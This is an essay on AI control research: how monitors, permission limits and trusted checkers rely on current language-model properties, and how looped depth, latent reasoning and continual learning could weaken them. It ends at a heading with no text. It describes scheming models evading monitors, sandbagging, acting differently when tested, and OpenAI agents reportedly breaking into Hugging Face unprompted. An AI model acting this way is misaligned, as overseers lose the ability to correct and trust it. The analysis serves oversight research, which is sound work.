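# Keeping AI control research useful if AI architecture changes

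## What AI control research assumes about the systems it studies

AI control is a branch of AI safety research on measures to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is trying to. *AI Control*, from Redwood Research, which introduced the approach, defines an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is badly misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people who run it. Researchers have developed and tested most control measures on language-model agents, which are large language models that run in a loop with tools so that they can act as well as answer. If developers start to build AI systems differently, some of this research will still apply and some will not, depending on what each result assumes about the system under study.

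### Control and alignment

Alignment research tries to produce systems that do not aim at harm, while control research plans for the possibility that alignment has failed. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* treats the two as separate lines of defence against scheming, in which a model hides its aims and works around safety measures to gain power eventually. A scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both lines fail. The essay compares control to security at a careful company, which assumes that some employees may be working for someone else and arranges things so that they cannot do much damage.

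Control appeals to researchers partly because they can test for it. Good behaviour cannot prove that a model is aligned, because a scheming model would also behave well while its developers were watching. Control depends only on what the model is able to do. In a control evaluation, a red team (people who play the attacker) looks for ways the model could cause an unacceptable outcome, trains the model to attempt them, and estimates how likely it is to succeed against the safety measures. Catching the model in the act counts as a success for the developers. Redwood Research does not claim much precision for the method. If an evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood would guess the real figure is 5% to 20%, since the red team may miss good attacks and the model may underperform on purpose.

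*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify a claim that their systems are safe, defines control measures as protocols and software that restrict how AI systems interact with the world. There are five broad classes:

- Limiting permissions means giving a system only the files, tools and network access that its task needs.
- Monitoring actions means checking what the system does, and stopping or escalating anything suspicious.
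- Reading the chain of thought means examining the text that a model writes while it works towards an answer.
- Reading internal states means looking inside the network, at the numbers it computes, for signs of something like deception.
- Checking one model with another usually means that a trusted model, often a weaker one that developers are confident is not working against them, reviews the work of a model they do not trust.

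Developers can combine these. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan to treat the model much like an untrusted insider, with access controls and logs. A cheap monitor would screen the model's outputs and pass doubtful cases to a more expensive one. All of this assumes that the developer keeps the model secure, since someone who stole it could run it without any of the control measures.

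### How a language-model agent works

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for applying them to text. Training sets the weights, which usually don't change when the model is used. Software splits the input text into short pieces called tokens, which pass through a stack of layers to produce one new token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

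Nearly all leading systems use a network design called the Transformer, which has a fixed number of layers. Each new token therefore gets a limited number of computing steps, which researchers call the model's depth. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares the model's process to working on scratch paper, because the model does the first part of a problem, writes down the intermediate result, and uses that note as input for the next part. These notes make up the chain of thought, and developers train reasoning models to write a long one before answering.

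The model itself can only produce text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, together with the code that connects them to the model. OpenAI calls the equivalent part of its coding agent, Codex, the "harness", and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how it works. The harness combines the user's request with written instructions and sends them to the model. The model returns either a closing message or a tool call, which is text that names an operation to carry out. If it is a tool call, the harness carries out the operation, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

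One request can go round this loop many times. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a request to fix a bug leads the agent to read several files, run the tests, edit the code, run the tests again, correct a style error and test once more. The main output is often the changed files on the user's machine, and the closing message only signals that the agent has finished. OpenAI explains that when the user writes again, the harness sends the earlier conversation along with the new message. This is necessary because the weights do not store what happened earlier.

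### What counts as a change of architecture

A system's architecture is its network structure, how it computes an answer, what it remembers and whether it keeps learning in use. In the mildest changes, a developer leaves the model unchanged and gives it a larger or more lasting memory in the scaffold. A bigger change would be a network that does more computing before each token, as *The Information* reported of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or a model whose weights keep changing after release. Latent reasoning, which takes place in internal number vectors instead of text, would be a bigger change still. The biggest would be a system that is not a language model at all. There are no sharp borders between these changes, since developers can add a new kind of layer to a Transformer now and phase out the old ones later.

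Where researchers draw the boundary of the system also matters. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a synthesis of AI safety research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, notes that an external safety filter can count as part of the system's design or as a control placed on it, depending on the boundary. A memory store raises the same problem. If a researcher tested "the model" and the developer later adds a memory that fills up over months, the network has not changed, but the test may no longer cover the system in use.

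### Six properties that control results often rely on

Control researchers deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about a model's intentions and competence. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* explains that a measure that works under these assumptions would also be enough if they turned out to be false. Assumptions about how the system is built have no such safety margin. If a measure needs a readable chain of thought and the next system does not write one, the measure fails, even if its designers were pessimistic about everything else. Six assumptions of this kind come up often.

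**Property 1: hard problems require written reasoning.** Suppose someone asks a model for the final order of five objects after a long list of reorderings. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so the model has to keep a running result, and a Transformer has to keep it in the text. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains, information moves only upwards through the layers within one pass, so a late result can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it down and reads it in again. Any long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this limit, the length of the longest computation that a system can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculates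 upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models.

The newest evidence comes from He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*. They treat a pass through a fixed number of layers as a "shallow" circuit, one whose depth does not grow with the length of the problem. The best accuracy that any such circuit $C$ can reach on a task is the task's ceiling:

$$\text{ceiling} = \sup_{C}\ \Pr\left[\,C(x) = y(x)\,\right]$$

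where $x$ is a randomly drawn problem and $y(x)$ its correct answer. (The full definition also fixes limits on the circuit's depth and size.) They then prove that if someone replaces a model's chain of thought with anything that ignores its content, such as filler, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. This holds for any Transformer, however its developers trained it. For one version of the reordering problem, with 60 possible answers, the ceiling on long lists is essentially the one-in-60 rate of guessing. Small Transformers that wrote out the running result solved every list length in the tests, and fell to chance when the researchers erased it. On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, open reasoning models lost between 0.52 and 0.82 of accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) without their chains. Nobody knows the ceiling for those problems, so the loss there is a measurement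 and not something the theorem predicted in advance.

The theorems strongly support one of the two things chain-of-thought monitoring needs, which is that the model has to write out its reasoning. They don't show that a person can read what it writes. Korbak and colleagues attribute that readability to training on human text, from which models learn to use ordinary language. The theorems also concern problems that keep growing. For a problem of a given size, a deeper network can do more before it has to write anything, and in experiments by He and colleagues, the length at which models without a chain of thought collapsed grew with the number of layers. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that it remains open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning.

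Even control evaluations that don't examine the model's internals depend on property 1. Redwood Research expects a red team to find better attacks than a scheming model could, partly because the red team has plenty of time to think. If monitors read the model's text, the model would have to work out its plan within a single forward pass.

**Property 2: the deployed weights are the weights that the developer tested.** If a company tests a coding agent in March and releases it with the same weights in April, the March results still describe the product. If the agent kept learning from its customers' work, those results would become less accurate each week. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind says it does not expect AI systems to edit their own weights in the foreseeable future, and it defers the risks that would follow. DeepMind also considers a model that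 learns so much from the text in front of it that its behaviour changes drastically, which could undo safety training even if the weights stay fixed. In 2025 it thought that this would probably require a significant change of architecture.

**Property 3: agents exchange information in readable text.** When one agent divides up a job and sends another a written brief, an overseer can read it. If two copies of a model passed each other internal vectors of numbers instead, the overseer would have nothing to read. Redwood Research anticipated this in its essay and expected that developers could still partly limit how much unreadable state the copies share. Those limits would last only as long as developers were willing to accept the trade-offs.

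**Property 4: actions pass through an interface where the developer can log and block them.** When an agent "deletes a folder", the model only writes a request, and the harness, which also manages permissions, either deletes the folder or blocks the request. This property depends more on the scaffold than on the network, so it is the most likely of the six to survive a change in architecture. An unfamiliar kind of model would still be a program that needs other software to reach the outside world. The log could become less useful, though, because a reviewer who can read a list of shell commands might not be able to interpret a stream of motor signals.

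**Property 5 is that a trusted model can understand the work it checks.** For example, an older model reviewing a newer one's code has to tell harmless cleanup from a planted flaw. Redwood Research considers this a basic limit on the approach. The only way it knows to rule out scheming with confidence is to show that a model isn't capable enough to scheme, and it gives GPT-4 as an example. Trusted models are therefore weak almost by definition, and too wide a gap between them and the strongest models causes problems. A new architecture could suddenly widen the gap if it made the strongest models much better and developers had no trusted weak model with that architecture.

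**Property 6: researchers can repeat a run from a saved state.** If an agent does something odd at step 40, a researcher can restore step 39 and run it fifty times to learn whether the action was a fluke. This is easy with current agents because their fixed weights and stored conversation capture most of what matters. According to Daniel Vaughan's *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code* (2026), a developer's walk-through of OpenAI's software, Codex keeps each conversation in a database, and the user can resume, branch or roll back the conversation from there. Repetition also helps in deployment. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms is useful if asking the model for another answer takes few resources. However, rolling back the conversation does not unsend an email, and a system that changed a little with every use would need a much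 fuller snapshot.

### The research bet and the price of hedging it

The six properties rest on a bet that the first systems for which control matters will resemble current language-model agents. Redwood Research focuses on what it calls early transformatively useful AI, the first systems that can substantially reduce the risk from later ones, for instance by greatly speeding up safety research. It does not expect control to hold for arbitrarily powerful AI. The properties therefore need to last only until those early systems arrive and for as long as people depend on them.

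Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes more broadly that the current paradigm will continue. It defines that paradigm as using more computation and data, turning them into capability through learning and search, and developing algorithms that do this more efficiently. According to DeepMind, if progress within the paradigm stalls, its plans become less relevant, but so does most of the danger. DeepMind acknowledges that if another paradigm takes over, many of the plans will no longer be appropriate and it would have to rethink its approach from the beginning.

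But this assumption is much easier to satisfy than the one control research needs. A network that reasons in internal vectors is still a product of computation, data, learning and search, so DeepMind could be right about the paradigm even if property 1 fails.

Researchers can hedge the bet that AI architecture won't change by putting some effort into results that would still hold on a different kind of system, or that they could re-establish there with little effort. They can write down what each result depends on, prefer measures that don't require looking inside the model, test on systems that differ from one another, and watch for early signs of change. All of this takes people and computing power away from making today's systems safer, and much of it will have been unnecessary if the architecture stays the same. An experimental architecture may never reach a leading product. Google DeepMind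 makes the general point that research on future problems may produce safeguards that later prove infeasible or unneeded.

Avoiding methods that may not outlast current architectures can also reduce safety now. Monitors that read the chain of thought can catch misbehaviour that monitors of actions alone would miss, so a team that declined to use them because they might not last would lose that protection. These drawbacks vary a good deal depending on which property of current systems researchers avoid relying on. Logging and blocking tool calls is worth doing whatever architecture comes next. It is much less clear what would replace a readable chain of thought, or how much effort should go into finding a replacement while the original still works.

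## How AI systems could change, and what each change would take away

In 2026 several developers released models that do more computing before they write each word. This could weaken property 1, the need to write out hard reasoning. Other possible changes are further from use. Some would leave the chain of thought intact but remove something else that control research relies on, such as the match between the weights a developer tested and the weights people use.

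### Recurrent depth

An ordinary Transformer passes each token through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, runs some of those layers several times before it produces the next token. The weights are the same on every pass, and each pass works on the internal numbers that the last one produced. If $L$ layers run $T$ times, the effective depth is

$$D = L \times T$$

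Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives several examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, runs 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Some designs loop only the middle of the network, so the layers before and after the loop count once. Huginn, a research model from 2025, has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after, so 32 loops give it an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

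Looping mainly saves memory, because the developer stores 22 layers' worth of weights instead of 44. The model still does about as much computation as one with 44 separate layers, and looping adds no room for knowledge. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a German experiment in which a 12-layer model that could repeat each layer up to three times beat an ordinary 36-layer model by 6.4% on mathematics benchmarks. The loops barely helped on questions about social situations or everyday physics.

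Researchers disagree about whether looping is worth the compute. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarises, estimates that a looped model needs 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same prediction error. But *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites another recent result in which more looping made models strictly worse at equal depth, once the researchers had chosen the best combination of model size and data. Models with many loops are also hard to train. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two loops because a third added little and made training slower and less stable. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reports stable training with 9 to 12 loops, though only in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

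Commercial models use few loops so far. Two developers quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026) announced looped models within days of each other in November. Thinking Machines Lab says its Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token, and the Chinese company Z.ai calls GLM-5.4 its first looped model. According to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026), GLM-5.4 runs 28 layers twice and has about 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai claims it matches models with two to three trillion. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, points out that the announcement contained no benchmark scores for the model itself. OpenAI has not confirmed the report that GPT-6 Astra uses loops.

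Recurrent depth weakens property 1 but doesn't remove it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a hypothetical harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of computation to work out. A model with 100 layers would have to write down intermediate results about ten times, and a monitor could catch it each time. If looping doubled the depth, the model would have to write them down about half as often. An ordinary network with 200 layers would have the same effect, so the effect on control depends on the total depth, however the developer achieves it.

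The theorem by He and colleagues still covers a looped model if the number of loops has a fixed cap, because the depth then doesn't grow with the length of the problem. It would not apply to a model that could loop for as long as a problem required. At present, the computation required discourages developers from building such a model. Each extra loop adds computation to every token, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more computation per token and more tokens.

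It isn't clear yet whether looped models write less in practice. Thinking Machines says Inkling 2 Mini reaches the right answer with fewer tokens, while Z.ai admits GLM-5.4 tends to reason at great length. Researchers have started to study directly how looping affects monitoring, as in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026).

Looping also complicates property 2, that the deployed weights are the ones the developer tested. The Decoder's *Huginn* reports that the model's developers randomly varied the number of loops between 1 and 64 during training, which lets whoever runs the model choose how many to use. A safety test at 8 loops may be weak evidence of how the same weights behave at 64.

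### Latent reasoning

In a written chain of thought, each token can carry at most about 17 bits of information to the next pass through the network if the model has 100,000 tokens to choose from. In latent reasoning, instead of choosing a token, the model feeds its final internal vector, which may hold thousands of numbers, directly back in as the next input.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, describe the steps. The model reads the prompt as usual. After a marker that opens the reasoning, it produces a series of vectors

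$$z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_K$$

each of which becomes the input for the next. After a closing marker it goes back to writing words. A model with $L$ layers can therefore do roughly $L \times K$ steps in a row without writing anything readable, and $K$ can be as large as the developer allows. This removes property 1.

Latent reasoning doesn't work well enough yet to replace text in leading models. Ferreira and colleagues compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model. On school mathematics problems, the version that wrote out its reasoning got 61.9% right, two latent versions, which reasoned in vectors, got 55.5% and 56.1%, and a version that answered immediately got 25.5%. The latent versions therefore achieved most of the improvement that written reasoning brought, with fewer steps. On common-sense questions, the version that answered immediately did best, which suggests that those questions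 needed little reasoning. One reason text is hard to replace, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that models learn to reason partly from human writing, and there is no similar supply of examples in vectors.

The same study found that how well monitoring worked depended more on the task, and on how much access the monitor had, than on whether the model reasoned in words or in vectors, which is somewhat reassuring for oversight. The researchers put the correct answer into the question as a hint, trained the models to rely on such hints, and tested whether various monitors could tell when the hint had changed a model's answer. The most reliable monitor was a small classifier that read the model's internal numbers as it gave its answer, and it worked for both kinds of reasoning.

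But these were tiny models with short chains of reasoning, and relying on a hint is much simpler than pursuing a hidden plan. The best monitor also needed labelled training examples and access to the model's internals. If leading models switched to latent reasoning, developers would have to replace a black-box measure that anyone can read with a white-box one built for each model.

There are also mixed designs. In the *Full-bandwidth transformer* paper from August 2026, which Raschka summarises, the model still writes every token but also passes its final vector from one token to the next. An overseer would see an ordinary chain of thought, but intermediate results could bypass it, so a visible chain of thought is weak evidence that property 1 holds. In a model with one billion parameters, the extra channel shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without reducing accuracy,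 but this effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

### BDH-CQ, a small model that reasons without words

The company Pathway has gone further and dropped written reasoning altogether. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, present a model with 150 million parameters that solves visual puzzles. It reads a few worked examples and updates an internal memory $S$ after each one. It then refines a working state $H$ over a fixed number of rounds $R$ and turns only the last state into an answer:

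$$H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S), \qquad \text{answer} = G(H_R)$$

The weights stay fixed throughout, and no step before the answer produces words.

BDH-CQ, allowed two attempts per task, solved 29.5% of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* notes that many other models have done far better.

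Pathway's main claim is that its system costs $0.0007 per task, about 11 times less than OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna on its low setting, which scored 34.2%. Pathway calculated its cost from 0.85 seconds on a chip that rents for $3 an hour. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because Pathway counts only its hardware time, while the figures for other systems come from the benchmark's public leaderboard and can be the prices customers pay. The advantage can also shrink quickly. Pathway's system was 57 times cheaper than Luna until OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July 2026.

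Co-authors from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced the score without access to the weights, and Live Science quotes Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the Transformer, as saying he replicated it too. But Pathway trained BDH-CQ on puzzles of this kind, and the model can't write software or hold a conversation. It also has trouble with longer problems. When sorting bars by height, it was almost always right with up to five bars, but with eight it got only 1 of 24 answers right.

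Pathway plans to scale the design up to 600 billion parameters and build a language model with it. Until that model exists, BDH-CQ is evidence of little more than efficient reasoning without words on a narrow task. Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret, so the outside checkers could test only inputs and outputs, and control researchers might face the same limit.

### Text diffusion

A diffusion model generates a whole block of text at once and revises it over several rounds. It starts with blanks or random tokens, predicts the token at every position, keeps the highest-confidence predictions and revises the rest. Google demonstrated an experimental diffusion model for text, Gemini Diffusion, in 2025. Raschka notes that current reasoning models still generate one token at a time.

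The effect on property 1 depends on what the model carries from one round to the next. If each round ends in a text draft, an overseer can save the drafts, and the model makes at most one pass through its layers between drafts. If the model carries vectors forward instead, $N$ rounds through $L$ layers amount to $L \times N$ steps without producing anything an overseer can read.

Even readable drafts from a diffusion model would be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought. A model that writes from left to right must write its reasoning before it can use the conclusion, but a diffusion model can settle on the answer in an early round and fill in the reasoning around it later. Readers therefore can't infer the order of the computation from the order of the text. Text diffusion otherwise leaves the six properties much as they are.

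### Agents that share internal states

While a language model reads a text, it stores a set of vectors for every token so that it doesn't have to process that token again. One agent could pass those vectors to another, which would then continue as if it had read the same text. This is easiest between copies of one model, since both represent text the same way. Sharing the vectors would save computation and give the second agent more detail than a written summary could.

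Agents in current products mostly share information as text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from a series on language-model agents, cites Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where several agents working on one task can share a file of written notes. The essay predicts that later agents will share a memory bank or even updates to their weights, because communicating only through text in their context windows is inefficient.

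If the agents' shared memory consists of vectors, property 3 (agents exchange information in readable text) no longer holds. Property 1 is weakened too, because a group of agents could divide up long reasoning and pass the intermediate results around without writing them down. The essay also describes a risk that goals could spread this way. If one agent picked up an undesirable goal during its work, others using the same memory might adopt it, and developers would have trouble noticing.

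### Continual learning: lasting memory and changing weights

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning after deployment. It can do this in two ways, which have very different consequences for control.

AI systems could gain a lasting memory without any change to their weights. The scaffold saves notes from one session and puts them into the prompt of a later one. Companies already sell memory as a feature. Mint's *Meta launches Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full AI models* describes "Active Memory", which helps Meta's models combine relevant information from conversations. If the memory is text, an overseer can read it and delete anything harmful. The text also gives monitors something extra to check, since what an agent saves may show what it is trying to do.

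The other way is to change the weights while the system is in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change a little whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. It would learn a team's conventions and stop repeating mistakes that people had corrected. But nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from the weights.

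If a system stores its memory as vectors, its weights stay fixed, but an overseer can't read what it has stored. If the model could also read and write this memory without producing tokens, there would be no limit on how long it could reason out of sight, as the continual learning essay points out. So whether developers build memory out of text matters a great deal for control.

#### How close continual learning is

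The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores knowledge across all its weights, so new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes one attempt to address this, Google's Nested Learning, in which some parts of the network change quickly, others slowly, and the deepest layers hardly at all. A prototype called Hope did better than a standard Transformer on language and common-sense tests, but Gabe Goodhart of IBM says the results do not solve forgetting.

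Opinions differ widely on how hard continual learning will be to achieve. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news publication Transformer, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the lack of it a major bottleneck that will last for years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The Oxford initiative thought in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still fairly far off. Douglas's prediction looks doubtful as the year ends. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's newest flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, still has a fixed knowledge cutoff of June 2026, as one would expect of a model that doesn't learn in use.

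#### Why safety tests would expire

A safety institute's report on CodeBot would describe only the version that the institute received. The Oxford initiative sets out how the model could drift away from that version over six months without anyone attacking it:

- CodeBot works with security researchers and learns more about breaking into software than it knew when the institute tested it.
- Users push back when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have good reasons. CodeBot learns to refuse less.
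- It learns what tests tend to look like and becomes more cautious during them than it is in ordinary use.

Testing more often would help, but it is expensive, and a system that learns from everything might also learn from the tests. A lasting text memory raises a milder version of the same problem. Evaluators can fill a memory with invented notes before a test, but according to the essay on continual learning, they probably couldn't imitate months of connected experience.

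#### Safety training would no longer come last

Safety training now comes near the end of a model's development, and the weights don't change during use. The continual learning essay calls this the last-mover advantage. Safety training loses this advantage if the model learns on the job, because deployment becomes another stage of training with a different aim. Developers choose training material with safety in mind, but learning on the job reinforces whatever gets the job done. The essay compares this to people who are paid by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. The Oxford initiative adds that safety training and job skills are stored in the same weights, so learning one can overwrite the other.

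The argument also applies to what a model knows. Some developers try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. An agent that keeps learning could learn that material later, possibly in pieces too small for a filter to detect.

Developers could try to regain final control over the model's behavior. The essay suggests giving the model a small amount of safety training every day before the updated version goes back to work, or limiting how far it can drift from the version the developer tested. It also suggests that companies are somewhat unlikely to offer agents with unlimited, unreadable updates to the public, because the risks are so obvious. This could change if such agents turned out to be much more capable, or if someone released one openly. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that AI could not invent whole new fields, as humans have done, without changing its weights. If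 he is right, companies might use such agents internally for their hardest research, where control matters a lot.

I think the last-mover argument is strong for changing weights and much weaker for text memory, which developers can inspect, edit or erase without retraining. But text is easy to copy. If an agent's personality and experience are all in a few files, someone who had those files could reproduce the agent without access to the weights.

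Weights that keep changing would also affect two other properties. Developers can trust the checking model only if it stays fixed, so the agent would gradually learn things that the checker has not learned (property 5). Developers would also have to keep the agent from learning from the checker's verdicts, since that would amount to training it to pass the checks. Repeating a run from a saved state (property 6) would become harder, though according to the essay, a learning method with reversible updates would probably not reduce capability much.

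### Systems that are not language models

Some researchers want to replace language models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes two main approaches, which can be combined. A world model learns to predict how a situation will change, often from video, and an agent can use the model to predict the results of actions before choosing one. Reinforcement learning from scratch means learning by trial and error, without any material prepared by humans.

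Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has founded AMI Labs to combine them. His design, JEPA, compresses what it observes into a more abstract state, drops unnecessary detail and predicts the next state instead of every pixel or word. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model of this type, has enabled a robot to move objects it had never seen before. Other world models already generate realistic images and help to train self-driving cars, and Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that it would build very large ones. For now, planning with world models works only on fairly short and specific tasks. Architectural changes can also be combined. *Looped World Models* (2026), for example, applies recurrent depth to world models.

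Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The rules are the older part. In the 1970s, researchers interviewed doctors about how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements, which left out everything the doctors couldn't put into words. In a neurosymbolic system, the neural network is meant to supply what such rules leave out.

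World models and reinforcement learning from scratch would take away more of the six properties than any other change. An agent that plans by predicting abstract states does not need to write down its reasoning. If a system learned only by trial and error, without human text, nothing in its training would lead it to use readable English. A trusted language model might also be unable to judge that system's work. Neurosymbolic systems could be easier to oversee than current models if the important steps happen in the rules, where a person can follow them, and about as hard to oversee as current models if those steps happen in the neural network.

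### Does scaling current systems suffice?

How much these changes matter depends partly on whether developers will need a new kind of system. The case for scaling current systems is that it keeps working. Transformer's survey of the alternatives acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship language models within ten days of each other. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, compared with 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

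The case against scaling is mostly about how models learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours of practice, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text and then stop learning. LeCun says scaling them will not lead to human-level AI, and Sutskever says the field has returned to an "age of research" in which new ideas matter more than size.

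I find the case for scaling more convincing for the next few years, which is the period control research mainly focuses on. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 were designed to test whether a system can learn a new skill from a few examples. Early AI systems did poorly on them, and many current models do much better. The sceptics may still be right about learning over months, which that benchmark doesn't measure.

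But even if scaling is enough, the six properties may not last. Z.ai and Thinking Machines use loops to get more out of the kind of model they already build, and companies add lasting memory for the same reason. The first transformatively useful systems could be language models, as control researchers expect, but write down less of their reasoning or change from week to week.

The table gives my assessment of each change. "Keeps" means measures that rely on the property should still work, "weakens" means they would work less well or need extra effort, and "removes" means developers could no longer rely on the property.

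| Change | 1. Hard problems require written reasoning | 2. Deployed weights are the tested weights | 3. Agents exchange readable text | 4. Developer can log and block actions | 5. Trusted model understands the work | 6. Researchers can repeat a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent depth | Weakens: more steps fit between words, but a capped loop still has a limit | Keeps, if the test used the same number of loops | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
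| Latent reasoning | Removes | Keeps | Keeps, unless agents also share their vectors | Keeps | Weakens: the checker sees the work without the reasoning behind it | Keeps |
| Text diffusion | Weakens: drafts may be unreadable, and the answer can come before the reasoning | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Shared internal states | Weakens: agents can divide up reasoning without writing it down | Keeps | Removes | Keeps | Weakens: the checker can't read what the agents told each other | Weakens: researchers must save the state of every agent involved |
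| Lasting text memory | Keeps | Keeps, though the memory can still change behaviour | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps, if the checker can read the memory | Keeps, if researchers save the memory too |
| Lasting memory in vectors | Removes, if the model can use it without writing tokens | Keeps, though the memory can still change behaviour | Weakens: copies may share the memory | Keeps | Weakens: the checker can't read the memory | Weakens: snapshots become larger |
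| Changing weights | Keeps | Removes | Weakens: copies may share updates | Keeps | Weakens: the agent learns things that its checker doesn't know | Weakens: each snapshot must include the weights |
| World models and reinforcement learning from scratch | Removes | Weakens: many designs aim to keep learning from experience | Removes: the agents may have no human language | Weakens: blocking still works, but the log is harder to interpret | Removes, until developers have a trusted model of the same kind | Weakens: simulations can restart, but the physical world can't |
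| Neurosymbolic systems | Weakens: rules are readable, but the neural part may not be | Keeps | Keeps, if agents exchange symbols that people can read | Keeps | Weakens: the checker may not know the system's symbols | Keeps |

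## GPT-6 Astra: a reported architecture change in a leading model

If a report in *The Information* is right, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first leading model to use recurrent depth. OpenAI's own tests show that Astra is harder to monitor than the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether recurrent depth contributed to this is disputed.

### The report and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built the model with looped layers. Shopifreaks' same-day summary, *OpenAI's upcoming Astra model uses a looping technique* (2026), says that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the chain of thought legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post written the next day, adds that *The Information* compared the approach to that of the research model Huginn.

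Many AI safety researchers were alarmed, partly because in July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without any human telling them to. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who pointed out that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what they had done. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several of the experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

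OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons unrelated to architecture. Pachocki had signed the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues that called for preserving this kind of monitoring (TNW, 2026). His co-authors included people from Redwood Research, which employs Ryan Greenblatt, now one of the critics.

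OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4, so outsiders can't turn Pachocki's ratio into a depth. He also didn't confirm or deny the loops. Greenblatt answered that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at much greater depth, whether its ability to reason without writing had jumped above the trend, and whether the design made it natural to add far more depth in the next model.

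OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, along with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Three days later, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was diminishing. OpenAI revised the system card several times during September, but the change log lists nothing about architecture. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures up to mid-October in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) and found that OpenAI had still not categorically confirmed the looped design.

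OpenAI has confirmed a limit on Astra's depth and a fall in monitorability. The claim that Astra uses loops rests on *The Information*'s reporting, although Kahn and others describe it as fact and Raschka treats it as a rumour. The number of loops is a guess. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* puts it at three or four, assuming that a looped model would have somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4 before looping.

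### What OpenAI measured

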